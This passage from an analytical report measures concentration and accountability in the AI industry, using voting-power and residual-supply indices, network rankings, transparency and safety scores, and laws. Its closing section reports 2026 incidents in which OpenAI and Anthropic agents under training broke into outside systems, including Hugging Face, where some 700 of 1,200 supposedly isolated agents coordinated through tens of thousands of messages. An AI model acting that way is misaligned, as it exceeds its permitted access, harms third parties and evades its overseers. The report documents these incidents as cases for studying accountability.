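It also makes volume nearly useless as an indicator. If one of the three developers without private messages generated another 100 trillion words, its share of all the text would rise from 24 to 78 per cent, but its model might hardly improve.

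Distillation weakens a data advantage more directly. A follower that trains its model on a leading model's answers can pick up some of what the leading model learned from private records, without seeing the records. A leader can restrict access to its own model's answers, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model that people run themselves.

Distillation might teach a follower's model to write business plans as good as the leader's, but it doesn't transfer a particular customer's years of documents and conversations. These are input data in Gans's sense, and they may keep that customer with the leader long after rivals have matched its model's general skills. If so, data is more likely to give a company lasting power by making it hard for customers to switch than by making its model permanently better.

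### Indicators for each kind of data

Researchers could already publish an indicator for each kind of data, but AI developers have the information that would show how much the data matters.

| Kind of data | Indicator possible from public evidence | What developers would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Share of text closed to each developer's crawler, on the same sites each year | Which sites they collected, and when |
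| Licensed collections | Announced licences, with the buyer, duration and any exclusivity | Prices, training rights and unannounced deals |
| User records | Estimated weekly users of each developer's products | How many conversations they train on, and how much the model improves |
| Synthetic data | Number of strong models whose terms let others train on their answers | Its share of training data, and which models produced it |

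The crawler indicator is the most practical, since Longpre and colleagues have shown that it can be computed from public archives alone. It should give a separate figure for each developer and cover login walls as well as robots.txt. The licence and user figures would be rougher, and their publishers would have to label the licence figure as a minimum and the user figure as a proxy.

Transparency scores for training data can show which developers disclose their sources, but even a full list of sources wouldn't show how much advantage a developer gets from its data. To measure that, a regulator would need the results of training with and without a private collection, and an estimate of how long a rival would take to assemble a substitute. Developers could report both confidentially, because publishing them would show competitors which data to buy.

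## Dependence: when a small share carries great power

The value of a private dataset, or of a supplier of chips or cloud services, depends partly on how hard it would be to replace. An actor's dependence on a supplier is how badly it would fare if that supplier refused to serve it. Market share is a poor guide to dependence, because customers may be able to replace a large supplier within a day but have no replacement for a small one.

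### When 49 votes are worth no more than one

Suppose three shareholders of an AI company have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Three groups can pass it:

- The holders of 50 and 49 votes have 99 together. If either of them leaves, the motion fails.
- The holders of 50 and 1 have exactly 51. Again, the motion fails if either leaves.
- All three have 100. The motion fails only if the holder of 50 leaves, because the other two have just 50 between them.

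The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting the winning groups that would lose without that voter. Suppose three voters hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and 51 votes are needed to win. The count is three for the first voter and one for each of the others, so their shares of the power are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The voter with 49 votes has no more power than the voter with 1.

Dahl's measure of power gives the same ratio. Suppose the other two shareholders each vote for or against at random. If the holder of 50 votes is in favour, the motion passes with probability 0.75, and if not, it cannot pass, so M is 0.75. For each of the other two, support raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, so M is 0.25.

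| Votes (51 needed) | HHI of the votes | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 4,902 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 51, 48, 1 | 4,906 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 49, 49, 2 | 4,806 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Moving one vote from the second shareholder to the first gives the first complete control, yet the HHI rises by only 4 points. In the last row, any two shareholders can pass a motion, so the one with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others.

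The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true. If the holder of 1 vote always sided with the holder of 50, the holder of 49 would never affect a result. The index also requires a fixed voting rule. Markets for compute have no such rule, but the amount of compute that customers need is a different kind of threshold.

### Pivotal suppliers

A supplier is pivotal if the others together cannot meet total demand. Economists who study electricity markets measure this with the residual supply index (RSI):

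RSI = (total capacity − capacity of the largest supplier) / demand

An RSI below 1 means the largest supplier is pivotal. The same calculation works for any other supplier if we subtract its capacity instead.

Suppose four cloud firms have capacities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. The HHI of their capacities is 3,000 at any level of demand. If demand is 50, the three smaller firms can supply 60, so the largest firm's RSI is 60/50 = 1.2. If demand rises to 75, its RSI falls to 60/75 = 0.8, and the smaller firms can no longer meet demand without it.

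| Demand | HHI | RSI | Pivotal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,000 | 1.2 | None |
| 75 | 3,000 | 0.8 | Those with 40 and 30 units |
| 95 | 3,000 | 0.63 | All four |

At a demand of 95, the firm with 10 units is pivotal because the others can supply only 90. In general, a supplier with a fraction *s* of total capacity becomes pivotal when demand exceeds 1 − *s* of that capacity. A firm with a tenth of total capacity can therefore have considerable power when demand exceeds nine-tenths of capacity, but it has none when demand is only half of capacity.

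### California in 2000 and 2001

California's electricity market showed how much power small suppliers can have when capacity is tight. CAISO's *Comments Of The California Independent System Operator Corporation Regarding the Supply Margin* (2002), a filing by the state's grid operator, reports that suppliers each had less than 10 per cent of the market and that the HHI was well below 2,000. The federal regulator used the HHI and a 20 per cent limit on market share to decide which suppliers could charge market prices, and it allowed all of these suppliers to do so.

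The cost of wholesale electricity then rose from 7.7 billion dollars in 1999 to 27 billion in 2000. Higher demand, less hydroelectric power and more expensive natural gas explain some of the increase. CAISO's analysts and other researchers they cite concluded that market power was also a primary cause.

In the peak hour of 2000, customers used 45,208 megawatts and total supply was 46,295, which left a margin of 1,087. The five largest suppliers other than the utilities each had between 2,825 and 3,926 megawatts, or about 6 to 8.5 per cent of supply, which was more than the margin and made each of them pivotal.

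That hour is an imperfect example because a grid also needs reserves in case a power station fails. When Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, included reserves in demand, the total for the 2000 peak exceeded all the available supply. Prices would probably have risen even if no supplier had tried to exploit the shortage. The 2001 peak is better evidence because supply, at 47,155 megawatts, exceeded demand with reserves, at 45,197. The largest supplier had 3,683 megawatts, about 8 per cent of supply, but without it the other suppliers could meet only 96 per cent of demand with reserves, an RSI of 0.96.

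CAISO compared the hourly index with how far prices exceeded an estimate of the competitive price. The figures for 2002 are preliminary.

| Summer | Hours with RSI below 1.0 | Hours with RSI below 1.1 | Average price above the competitive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 43% | 67% |
| 2001 | 3% | 33% | 14% |
| 2002 | 2% | about 10% | 4% |

In the hourly data for November 1999 to October 2000, prices were close to the competitive estimate when the RSI was about 1.2 and roughly twice as high when it was 1.0. Suppliers could therefore raise prices even when none of them was quite pivotal. CAISO argues that a few large suppliers, bidding against one another every hour, can learn to hold back output without agreeing to, so it proposed a limit of 1.1 instead of 1.

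The comparison relies on the estimate of the competitive price. Brennan's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* gives the usual rationale for comparing price with cost. A firm with no influence over the price keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, so a large gap between price and cost suggests that firms do have influence. However, a gap can also appear when every power station is already running at full capacity. CAISO was also trying to persuade the regulator to adopt an index it had designed.

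Other changes helped bring prices down. Between the summers of 2000 and 2001, the share of hours with an RSI below 1.1 fell only from 43 to 33 per cent, while the average markup fell from 67 to 14 per cent. By then, Californians had cut their use of electricity, more suppliers had long-term contracts, and the federal regulator had capped prices across the western states. A regulator can limit how much a pivotal supplier gains from its opportunity to exploit customers.

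CAISO also calculated the effect of adding 5,050 megawatts of capacity in 2000 that the large suppliers did not control. The largest of these suppliers' share of peak supply would have fallen from 8.5 to 7.6 per cent, and the number of hours in the year when its index was 1.1 or lower would have fallen from 2,044 to 521. The added capacity would have reduced its power far more than the change in its share suggests.

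### Applying the index to chips and cloud services

Akimitsu's market shares are enough for a first calculation about AI hardware. If a supplier's market share *s* equals its share of capacity, the supplier is pivotal (demand cannot be met without it) unless total capacity is at least 1/(1 − *s*) times demand.

| Supplier | Share | Capacity needed for it not to be pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in advanced packaging | 90% | 10 times demand |
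| Largest maker of high-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 2.3 times demand |
| A memory maker with a fifth of the market | 20% | 1.25 times demand |
| California's largest electricity supplier in 2001 | 8% | 1.09 times demand |

TSMC would remain pivotal with any plausible amount of spare capacity, because the industry as a whole would need ten times the packaging capacity it uses before buyers could do without TSMC. The high HHI for packaging therefore reflects a real dependence. A memory maker with a fifth of the market is pivotal only if its rivals lack the spare capacity to replace its output, which neither its share nor the HHI measures.

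Losing a chip supplier also has slower effects than losing a power station. A grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, but data centres can keep using the chips they already own if deliveries stop. An RSI for chips should therefore specify a period, such as six months, and count the supply that rivals could add in that time. Cloud computing is more like electricity, because a provider cannot save an unused hour of computing for later and a customer's service may stop as soon as the customer loses access.

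Calculating an RSI for cloud services requires data on each provider's working and idle capacity, by region and chip type, and on customer demand, including waiting lists. Estimates of chip ownership, such as Epoch AI's, can't replace these data. Google owned about a quarter of AI compute at the end of 2025, but it uses much of that for its own products, so other companies would lose less than a quarter of supply if Google stopped renting out chips.

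CAISO also subtracts from a supplier's capacity whatever it has sold at a fixed price under long-term contracts, because the supplier gains nothing on those sales by pushing up the market price. In the example of four cloud firms, suppose demand is 75 and the largest firm has committed 25 of its 40 units. It can withhold only 15, so the RSI is 85/75, or about 1.13, instead of 0.8. This adjustment assumes that the firm honours its contracts, so it works when the concern is a firm that wants higher prices, but less well when the concern is a government that could order the firm to break them.

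A customer who cannot switch suppliers remains dependent on its current one even when the RSI is high. If four equal cloud firms face demand equal to half their combined capacity, the RSI is 1.5, but it is in effect 0 for a company whose software runs on only one of them. Regulators could calculate a separate RSI for each group of customers, such as those who depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, and count only the capacity that the group could switch to within a month. Cloud providers have most of the necessary records and could supply them confidentially.

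In a severe shortage, when demand exceeds total capacity, every supplier is pivotal, however small. The RSI still shows that the market is vulnerable, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding which suppliers to watch, because a simple list of pivotal suppliers includes all of them.

### Cheap inputs that are hard to replace

A supplier of an input can harm its users by charging more or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu uses the input's share of a product's cost to distinguish these two threats:

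θ = px / C

Here *p* is the price of the input, *x* is the quantity that goes into each unit of the product, and *C* is the total cost of that unit. If the price of the input rises slightly, the cost of the product rises by θ times as much in percentage terms:

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

If electricity is 20 per cent of a product's cost, a 10 per cent increase in the price of electricity makes the product 2 per cent more expensive to produce.

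Suppose a chip costs 3,000 dollars to make and contains 30 cents' worth of gallium. These numbers are invented, but Akimitsu describes gallium as a negligible part of a chip's cost. In this example, gallium's share of the cost is 0.0001. If its price rises tenfold, the chip costs an extra 2.70 dollars to make, an increase of less than 0.1 per cent. But without gallium, the manufacturer cannot make the chip and loses the entire sale.

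This is why the main threat from a country that controls a cheap mineral is an export ban, such as the one China imposed on gallium sales to the United States in 2024. A study of prices alone would show little risk, but the HHI for gallium does at least reveal the dominant supplier.

Inputs that cost little are also cheap to stockpile. Enough gallium for a million of these chips would cost $300,000, compared with $3 billion to make the chips. A manufacturer with a year's supply can ignore a threatened cutoff that would halt a competitor's production within weeks. An indicator of dependence on minerals should therefore include stocks, measured in months of use. Stockpiling helps less with packaging, because companies can store only finished chips, which are expensive and lose value as better ones appear.

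Users can also reduce *x*, the amount they need per unit. According to Akimitsu, manufacturers use nearly 30 per cent less rare-earth material per unit than in 2010, and the US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43 per cent. Replacing a material completely is harder. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, yet manufacturers have not made the switch to aluminium that many people expected once copper cost three times as much. A list of known substitutes may therefore make buyers look less dependent than they are.

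Electricity is a partial exception, because it is the largest operating cost for a company running a model, but it is a small share of the total once the cost of chips is included. Access can matter more than price here too, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

### Suppliers several steps away

A company can depend on suppliers it never deals with. Suppose ten developers each rent compute from two of three cloud firms, and all three cloud firms use chips packaged by the same company. The cloud firms have seven or eight business ties each, and the packaging company has only three. If one cloud firm closes, every developer still has another, but if the packaging company closes, nobody gets new chips.

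To study relationships like these across the industry, Cen and colleagues built a network from their documents on AI companies, dated November 2022 to October 2026. Each tie runs from provider to recipient, or both ways for a partnership. After removing rarely mentioned actors and unclear relationships, they had 4,520 actors and about 37,000 ties. They ranked the actors in several ways.

| Measure | What it captures | Highest-ranked actors |
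|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of ties | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| Betweenness | How often an actor is on the shortest path between two others | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| PageRank | Ties, with extra weight for those from highly ranked actors | OpenAI, Nvidia, Google |
| Two-step reach | Number of actors within two steps downstream | Nvidia, Google, Microsoft |
| SpringRank | How far upstream an actor is, judged by who supplies whom | TSMC, Groq, Crusoe |

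An actor's number of ties can be quite different from the number of companies that depend on it, even indirectly. Amazon has 522 ties, little more than half of OpenAI's 981, but it reaches more actors within two steps (1,660 compared with 1,569). TSMC is not among the fifteen actors with the most ties, yet it comes first when SpringRank orders suppliers by how far upstream they are.

The way the researchers collected the data strongly affects the other rankings. All fifteen actors with the highest degree are among the 36 companies that the researchers searched for by name every month. Google and Nvidia would probably rank highly in any map of the industry, but the companies on the search list had a much better chance of accumulating ties than those found only in passing. TSMC's position is more convincing because it was not on the list.

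Even SpringRank does not place ASML among the six highest-ranked actors, although ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips and should be upstream of TSMC. The ranking excludes any actor with fewer than 50 ties, counting repeated ones, so it can easily leave out a monopolist that sells to a handful of chipmakers.

Cen and colleagues count ties without weighting them by money or importance, so a cloud contract worth billions of dollars and a small pilot project each count as one tie. They merge reports of the same relationship within a month, but count it again if it appears in the news the next month. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months of the data, while a vital supplier that attracts little publicity might appear once.

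The individual entries appear to be accurate. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships and confirmed every detail of 45. They could not check the sources for four others, and the remaining one was listed as a proposed deal but should have been listed as established. This check is good evidence that the listed ties exist, but it does not show how many others are missing. The searches missed private deals, and because they were in English and ran only from San Francisco, they probably also missed many companies that rarely appear in the English-language press.

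### Why inequality can rise as concentration falls

Cen and colleagues also calculated concentration indices for established ties between companies, using each company's share of the ties. Their HHIs run from 0 to 1.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 0.020 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 0.054 | 18 |
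| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 0.012 | 83 |

As with the stakes in Bittensor, the Gini coefficient is very high while the HHI is low. The best-connected tenth of the companies have 80 per cent of the ties, but that tenth contains more than 360 companies. Neither figure can be compared with the HHI thresholds for mergers, which apply to shares of sales. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

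Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen, because the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and the effective number all increased roughly between December 2022 and June 2026. The first two increases do indicate greater inequality. But a higher effective number indicates less concentration, because it means a lower HHI and, as they themselves explain, a more equal distribution.

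The indices can disagree like this when a network gains both large actors and many small ones. Suppose it starts with five companies that have 16 ties each and five that have 4 each. Later, ten companies have 16 ties each and 90 others have 1 each.

| | Companies | Gini | HHI (0 to 1) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 | 0.30 | 0.136 | 7.4 |
| Later | 100 | 0.54 | 0.042 | 23.6 |

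The Gini coefficient rises because most of the companies now have hardly any ties. The effective number also rises, because there are twice as many well-connected companies and none has as large a share as before. The effective number as a fraction of all companies is closer to what the Gini coefficient measures, and it falls from about three-quarters to less than a quarter.

A customer who cares about the number of major suppliers would see the rising effective number as a sign that the network is becoming less concentrated. Some of the increase in the number of actors may come from wider press coverage of AI, which would bring more small companies into the data and raise the Gini coefficient even if nothing else changed.

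### Dependence in both directions

Suppliers can also depend on their customers. Cen and colleagues found that Microsoft provides cloud services to OpenAI, which has committed to buying another $250 billion worth. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose one of its largest orders and damage a company in which it has invested. A threat to do so is therefore less believable than it would be against a small customer, and Bachrach and Baratz argue that a threat works only if its target believes it.

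Investment can also give a supplier a say in its customers' decisions without any threat. ASML invested 1.3 billion euros in the French developer Mistral AI in 2025 for about 11 per cent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. A ranking based on who supplies whom would not count that seat.

A simple measure of mutual dependence would compare the supplier's share of the customer's purchases with the customer's share of the supplier's sales. Suppose a developer rents 90 per cent of its compute from one cloud firm and provides 2 per cent of that firm's revenue. The cloud firm would survive losing the developer, but the developer might not survive losing the cloud firm. If the developer instead provides 70 per cent of the revenue, each could ruin the other. The cloud firm's share of the wider market could be 5 per cent in both cases, so market share alone would not show the difference.

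## Formal accountability: transparency scores, safety grades and legal powers

A customer that cannot switch suppliers is safer if another body can question and punish the supplier. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, uses the term "forum" for a body to which an actor must explain its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. An ombudsman or audit office usually cannot enforce its recommendations, but it can expose a failure to a parliament with more power. Consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them, but without that possibility the actor is just volunteering information.

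Transparency can help a forum hold a developer to account, but it is not accountability. If a developer publishes a 200-page safety report, nobody in particular has to read it, and the developer may not have to answer questions about it. Good conduct is not accountability either, because a developer that tests its models carefully and cancels the dangerous ones is still unaccountable if it answers to nobody.

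A forum also has to know whom to question, which is difficult when so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that outsiders can't tell who was responsible. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands". A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member, or each person according to what they did. In AI the problem extends across companies, since one may train a model, another adapt it and a third run it. The scores discussed below rate each company as a whole, so they don't show whether anyone inside it would face consequences for a reckless release.

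### Three kinds of check

V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions worldwide, divides checks on governments into vertical, horizontal and diagonal ones. The table adds the nearest equivalents for AI.

| Kind of check | On a government | On an AI developer | On a state's use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Voters and political parties | Shareholders who elect the board | Voters, if they know how the state uses AI |
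| Horizontal | Courts, legislatures and oversight agencies | Regulators, courts and independent directors | Courts and legislatures that can demand a system's records |
| Diagonal | Press and civil society | Journalists, outside researchers and whistleblowers | The same groups, if they can see contracts and test results |

The equivalents for a developer are imperfect. Most people affected by a model have no vote in the company that made it, and shareholders may want a faster release than the public does. If a founder holds most of the votes, the other shareholders cannot remove the board. A government can also be both a developer's regulator and one of its largest customers, so punishing the developer might disrupt the government's own work.

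*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) turns the three kinds of check into indices covering 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016. The indices are based on experts' ratings of what institutions do in practice, which may differ from what is written in the constitution. An item-response model, also used to score exams, combines the ratings into an estimate of an underlying level that nobody observes directly. Suppose one expert rates a legislature 2 out of 4 and another rates it 3. If the first expert rates nearly every country lower than other experts do, the model can attribute much of the difference to that expert's strictness.

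A second model combines the results in stages. For example, it first uses four indicators to estimate how well judges oversee the government. It then combines that estimate with indicators for the legislature, other investigating bodies and the executive's self-restraint in the horizontal index. Experts cannot rate how well a legislature questions ministers if a country has no legislature, so the model treats the absence as a sign of weaker accountability instead of as missing data. An index for AI developers would need a similar rule for countries that have no AI regulator.

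Countries that are strong on one kind of check tend to be strong on the others. The horizontal and vertical indices correlate at 0.72, and each correlates with the diagonal index at more than 0.8. The exceptions are mainly countries with weak accountability. In 2016 Iran had comparatively strong oversight bodies despite low accountability overall, while Bangladesh had a weak horizontal score but an active civil society. AI developers may also be exceptions, because the press can follow a company closely in a country where no regulator has authority over it.

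### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. Two researchers independently scored each developer on each indicator and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

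The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. However, only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after the initial training run.

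Participation also fell. In 2024 all 14 developers submitted their own reports, which let them publish information specially for the index. In 2025 only seven of 13 did, and the researchers searched for public information about the other six, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points. Disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence of a real decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the compute, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

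Companies that took part clarified or added information on about 19 indicators each after seeing their provisional results, and their final scores were 9.7 points higher on average. The index therefore partly measures how much staff time a company devotes to it.

A company can also earn points by explaining why it cannot answer. A developer that rents its compute and doesn't know how much energy its training used gets the point if it says so and names the cloud provider. It also generally gets the point if it makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. This is reasonable for a measure of openness, because outsiders learn whom to ask, but it doesn't make anyone more accountable for the energy used.

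Only three indicators directly concern accountability: whether the developer has a body that reviews models before release, a policy protecting whistleblowers, and disclosed commitments to governments. The review body can be internal and does not need the power to stop a release. A developer with none of the three could still score 97 by satisfying every other indicator.

The index also misses accountability in private. If a developer gave a regulator complete records of its training data, answered every question and faced a fine for lying, it would be highly accountable in Bovens's sense. But it would earn no points for those records unless it also published the information.

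Outsiders tend to learn least about the developers with the most power. IBM estimated that the 8-billion-parameter version of its top-scoring model family cost about $10 million to build, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to use the most of it. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, stated how much compute their final training run used. No developer published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Researchers need both compute and usage figures to measure concentration.

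### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asks a group of AI experts to grade companies from A+ to F. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, information sharing, and governance and accountability. The table compares its overall scores with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

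| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

Six of the seven companies graded in both editions improved their scores. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. All four still scored higher than a year before. Improvements in other areas may have outweighed the lost commitments, or the experts may have graded differently. A company's score can therefore rise even though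 it has dropped a promise that outsiders could have held it to.

Small changes in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic's 2.66 was almost as close to a B−.

Expert graders can give less credit to a safety policy they consider empty, which is harder to do with yes-or-no indicators. But a company can still raise its overall grade without becoming more accountable. The overall scores are close to plain averages of the six domain grades, so the governance and accountability grade seems to count for about a sixth. If a company with a score of 2.0 published much more and went from a D to a B in information sharing, its overall score would rise by about a third of a point, enough for a C+, even if its governance did not change.

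eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Denying credit for empty gestures

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents the AI Pluralism Index, which is meant to be harder to game. The index rates how far people affected by AI can influence its development, and accountability is one of its four equally weighted parts. Companies get no credit for principles without a mechanism for applying them. An advisory body counts only if it has a charter, a list of members, a meeting schedule and published results. A complaints channel does not count if it is ordinary customer support with no deadlines or appeals. Independent audits with published findings earn more than a company's own assurances.

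These rules leave many indicators without usable evidence, so Mushkani calculates a range. Let K be a company's average score on the indicators with evidence and C the fraction of indicators that have it. If every indicator without evidence scores 0, the result is the lower bound, and if every one scores 1, it is the upper bound:

lower bound = CK

upper bound = CK + (1 − C)

In a pilot with evidence gathered up to September 2025, OpenAI had the highest K, 0.32, with evidence for about 40 per cent of indicators. Anthropic had a K of 0.20, with evidence for 28 per cent. If coverage was the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap so much that OpenAI's first place is very uncertain.

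Mushkani recommends that buyers use the lower bound, which gives companies a reason to document what they do. But the index counts only public evidence. Like the transparency index, it gives no credit for records that a company shows to a regulator in confidence.

### Promises to the White House

Another way to assess companies is to check whether they keep their own promises. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. Wang and colleagues examined the public evidence that companies were keeping these commitments in a 2025 study, which Wan and colleagues summarise. The evidence was weakest for the commitment on weights, about which 11 of the 16 had published nothing by the end of 2024.

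In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 developers disclosed how they protect their weights. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend. But Wan and colleagues say their requests prompted some new disclosures, so a score can change what companies publish even though its makers have no legal power.

Publishing a description of security measures is much easier than proving that they work. A company could gain credit for a description that no outsider had checked, while a company with excellent but secret security would get none. The commitment itself also gave nobody the power to fine a company that broke it.

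### Who can compel developers

Laws can supply each part of Bovens's definition. A duty to inform makes a developer explain itself, a right to inspect lets a forum ask its own questions, and a power to sanction makes consequences possible. The main arrangements for large developers in late 2026 include the following.

| Arrangement | Start | Duty to inform | Right to inspect | Power to sanction |
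|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, penalties August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Yes | No general right | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | Limited, if any | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary outside audit | No |

The EU has the broadest powers. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and order it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Most of what developers tell the Commission stays confidential, but they must publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to improve transparency about data, where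 developers have consistently scored badly.

Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed all of it and xAI had signed part. The number of signatures understates the law's reach because its duties also bind companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, if they offer their models in the EU.

California requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on an estimate by Epoch AI. A penalty of that size may matter little to a large developer, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit may deter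 it more. New York's law imposes similar publishing and reporting duties.

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The auditor would be a forum in Bovens's sense only if it could choose its own questions and the company could face consequences for a bad report.

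Counting the forums a developer answers to would be a poor measure of accountability. Bovens notes that different forums want different information and judge conduct by different standards. A developer might satisfy one regulator by publishing details that another wants kept secret. Lührmann and colleagues also warn that overseers who disagree can weaken one another, so a developer with five forums may be less constrained than one with two.

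An inventory of powers shows which checks exist, but not whether they affect developers' decisions. Suppose two countries have the same entry in the inventory because each allows a fine of $100 million for releasing a model without proper tests. In both, the delay from testing would cost a developer $20 million. In the first country, the regulator has three inspectors, and developers put the chance of a fine at 1 in 100. The expected fine is $1 million, so skipping the tests is cheaper. In the second, the regulator has a hundred inspectors, and developers put the chance at 1 in 2. The expected fine is $50 million, so testing is cheaper.

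## Accountability in practice: do checks change what developers do?

A check on a developer works if the developer acts differently because of it. Dahl's measure of power applies here, with a regulator, court or journalist as A and the developer as B. Suppose a developer would cancel an unsafe release with probability 0.9 if a regulator could intervene and 0.2 if nobody could. The regulator's power over that decision is the difference, 0.7. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the regulator's power is 0, even though outsiders see the same cancelled release.

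Researchers cannot observe the same decision both with and without a regulator, so they have to infer the regulator's effect from real incidents. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) got into outside organisations' computer systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing them.

### Six measures of effect

Two of the measures are lengths of time:

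detection time = date someone recognised the incident − date it happened

disclosure time = date the affected party learned of it − date someone recognised it

A long detection time suggests nobody was watching closely, while a long disclosure time means somebody knew and did not tell the people affected. Regulators and the public may find out even later, so researchers should record those dates too.

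It also matters who found the incident, because a developer can choose which mistakes to admit if no one else can find them. A developer's account of an incident is verifiable if outsiders can check it against evidence the developer did not select. A sanction is a penalty or binding order, so a request for information doesn't count. It is hardest to measure whether a check changed a decision that would otherwise have stood.

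| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: three organisations | OpenAI: Medicare portal | Anthropic: State Department forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | April onwards | 19 June | May and August |
| Detection time | Up to 5 days (Hugging Face), 9 days (OpenAI) | 3–4 months from the first breach to publication | Up to 54 days | About 4 months for the May case |
| Disclosure time | Under 10 days for OpenAI's role | Included above | At least 29 days | About 2 weeks |
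| Who found it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic reported it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Could outsiders check? | Partly, through two outside reviews | Public account is mainly Anthropic's | Partly, from government emails | Partly, from the department's records |
| Sanction by early December | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Changed decision | Probably: a search of old records | Some training paused, cause unclear | Faster notice promised | Less internet access in tests |

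### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and news coverage. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public, and Anthropic did the same with its own July disclosure.

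Two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI testing group METR, published reviews on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also drew conclusions about the agents' motives. Hugging Face could not have learned all this from its own systems, because some of the evidence was in the agents' messages to one another on OpenAI's side.

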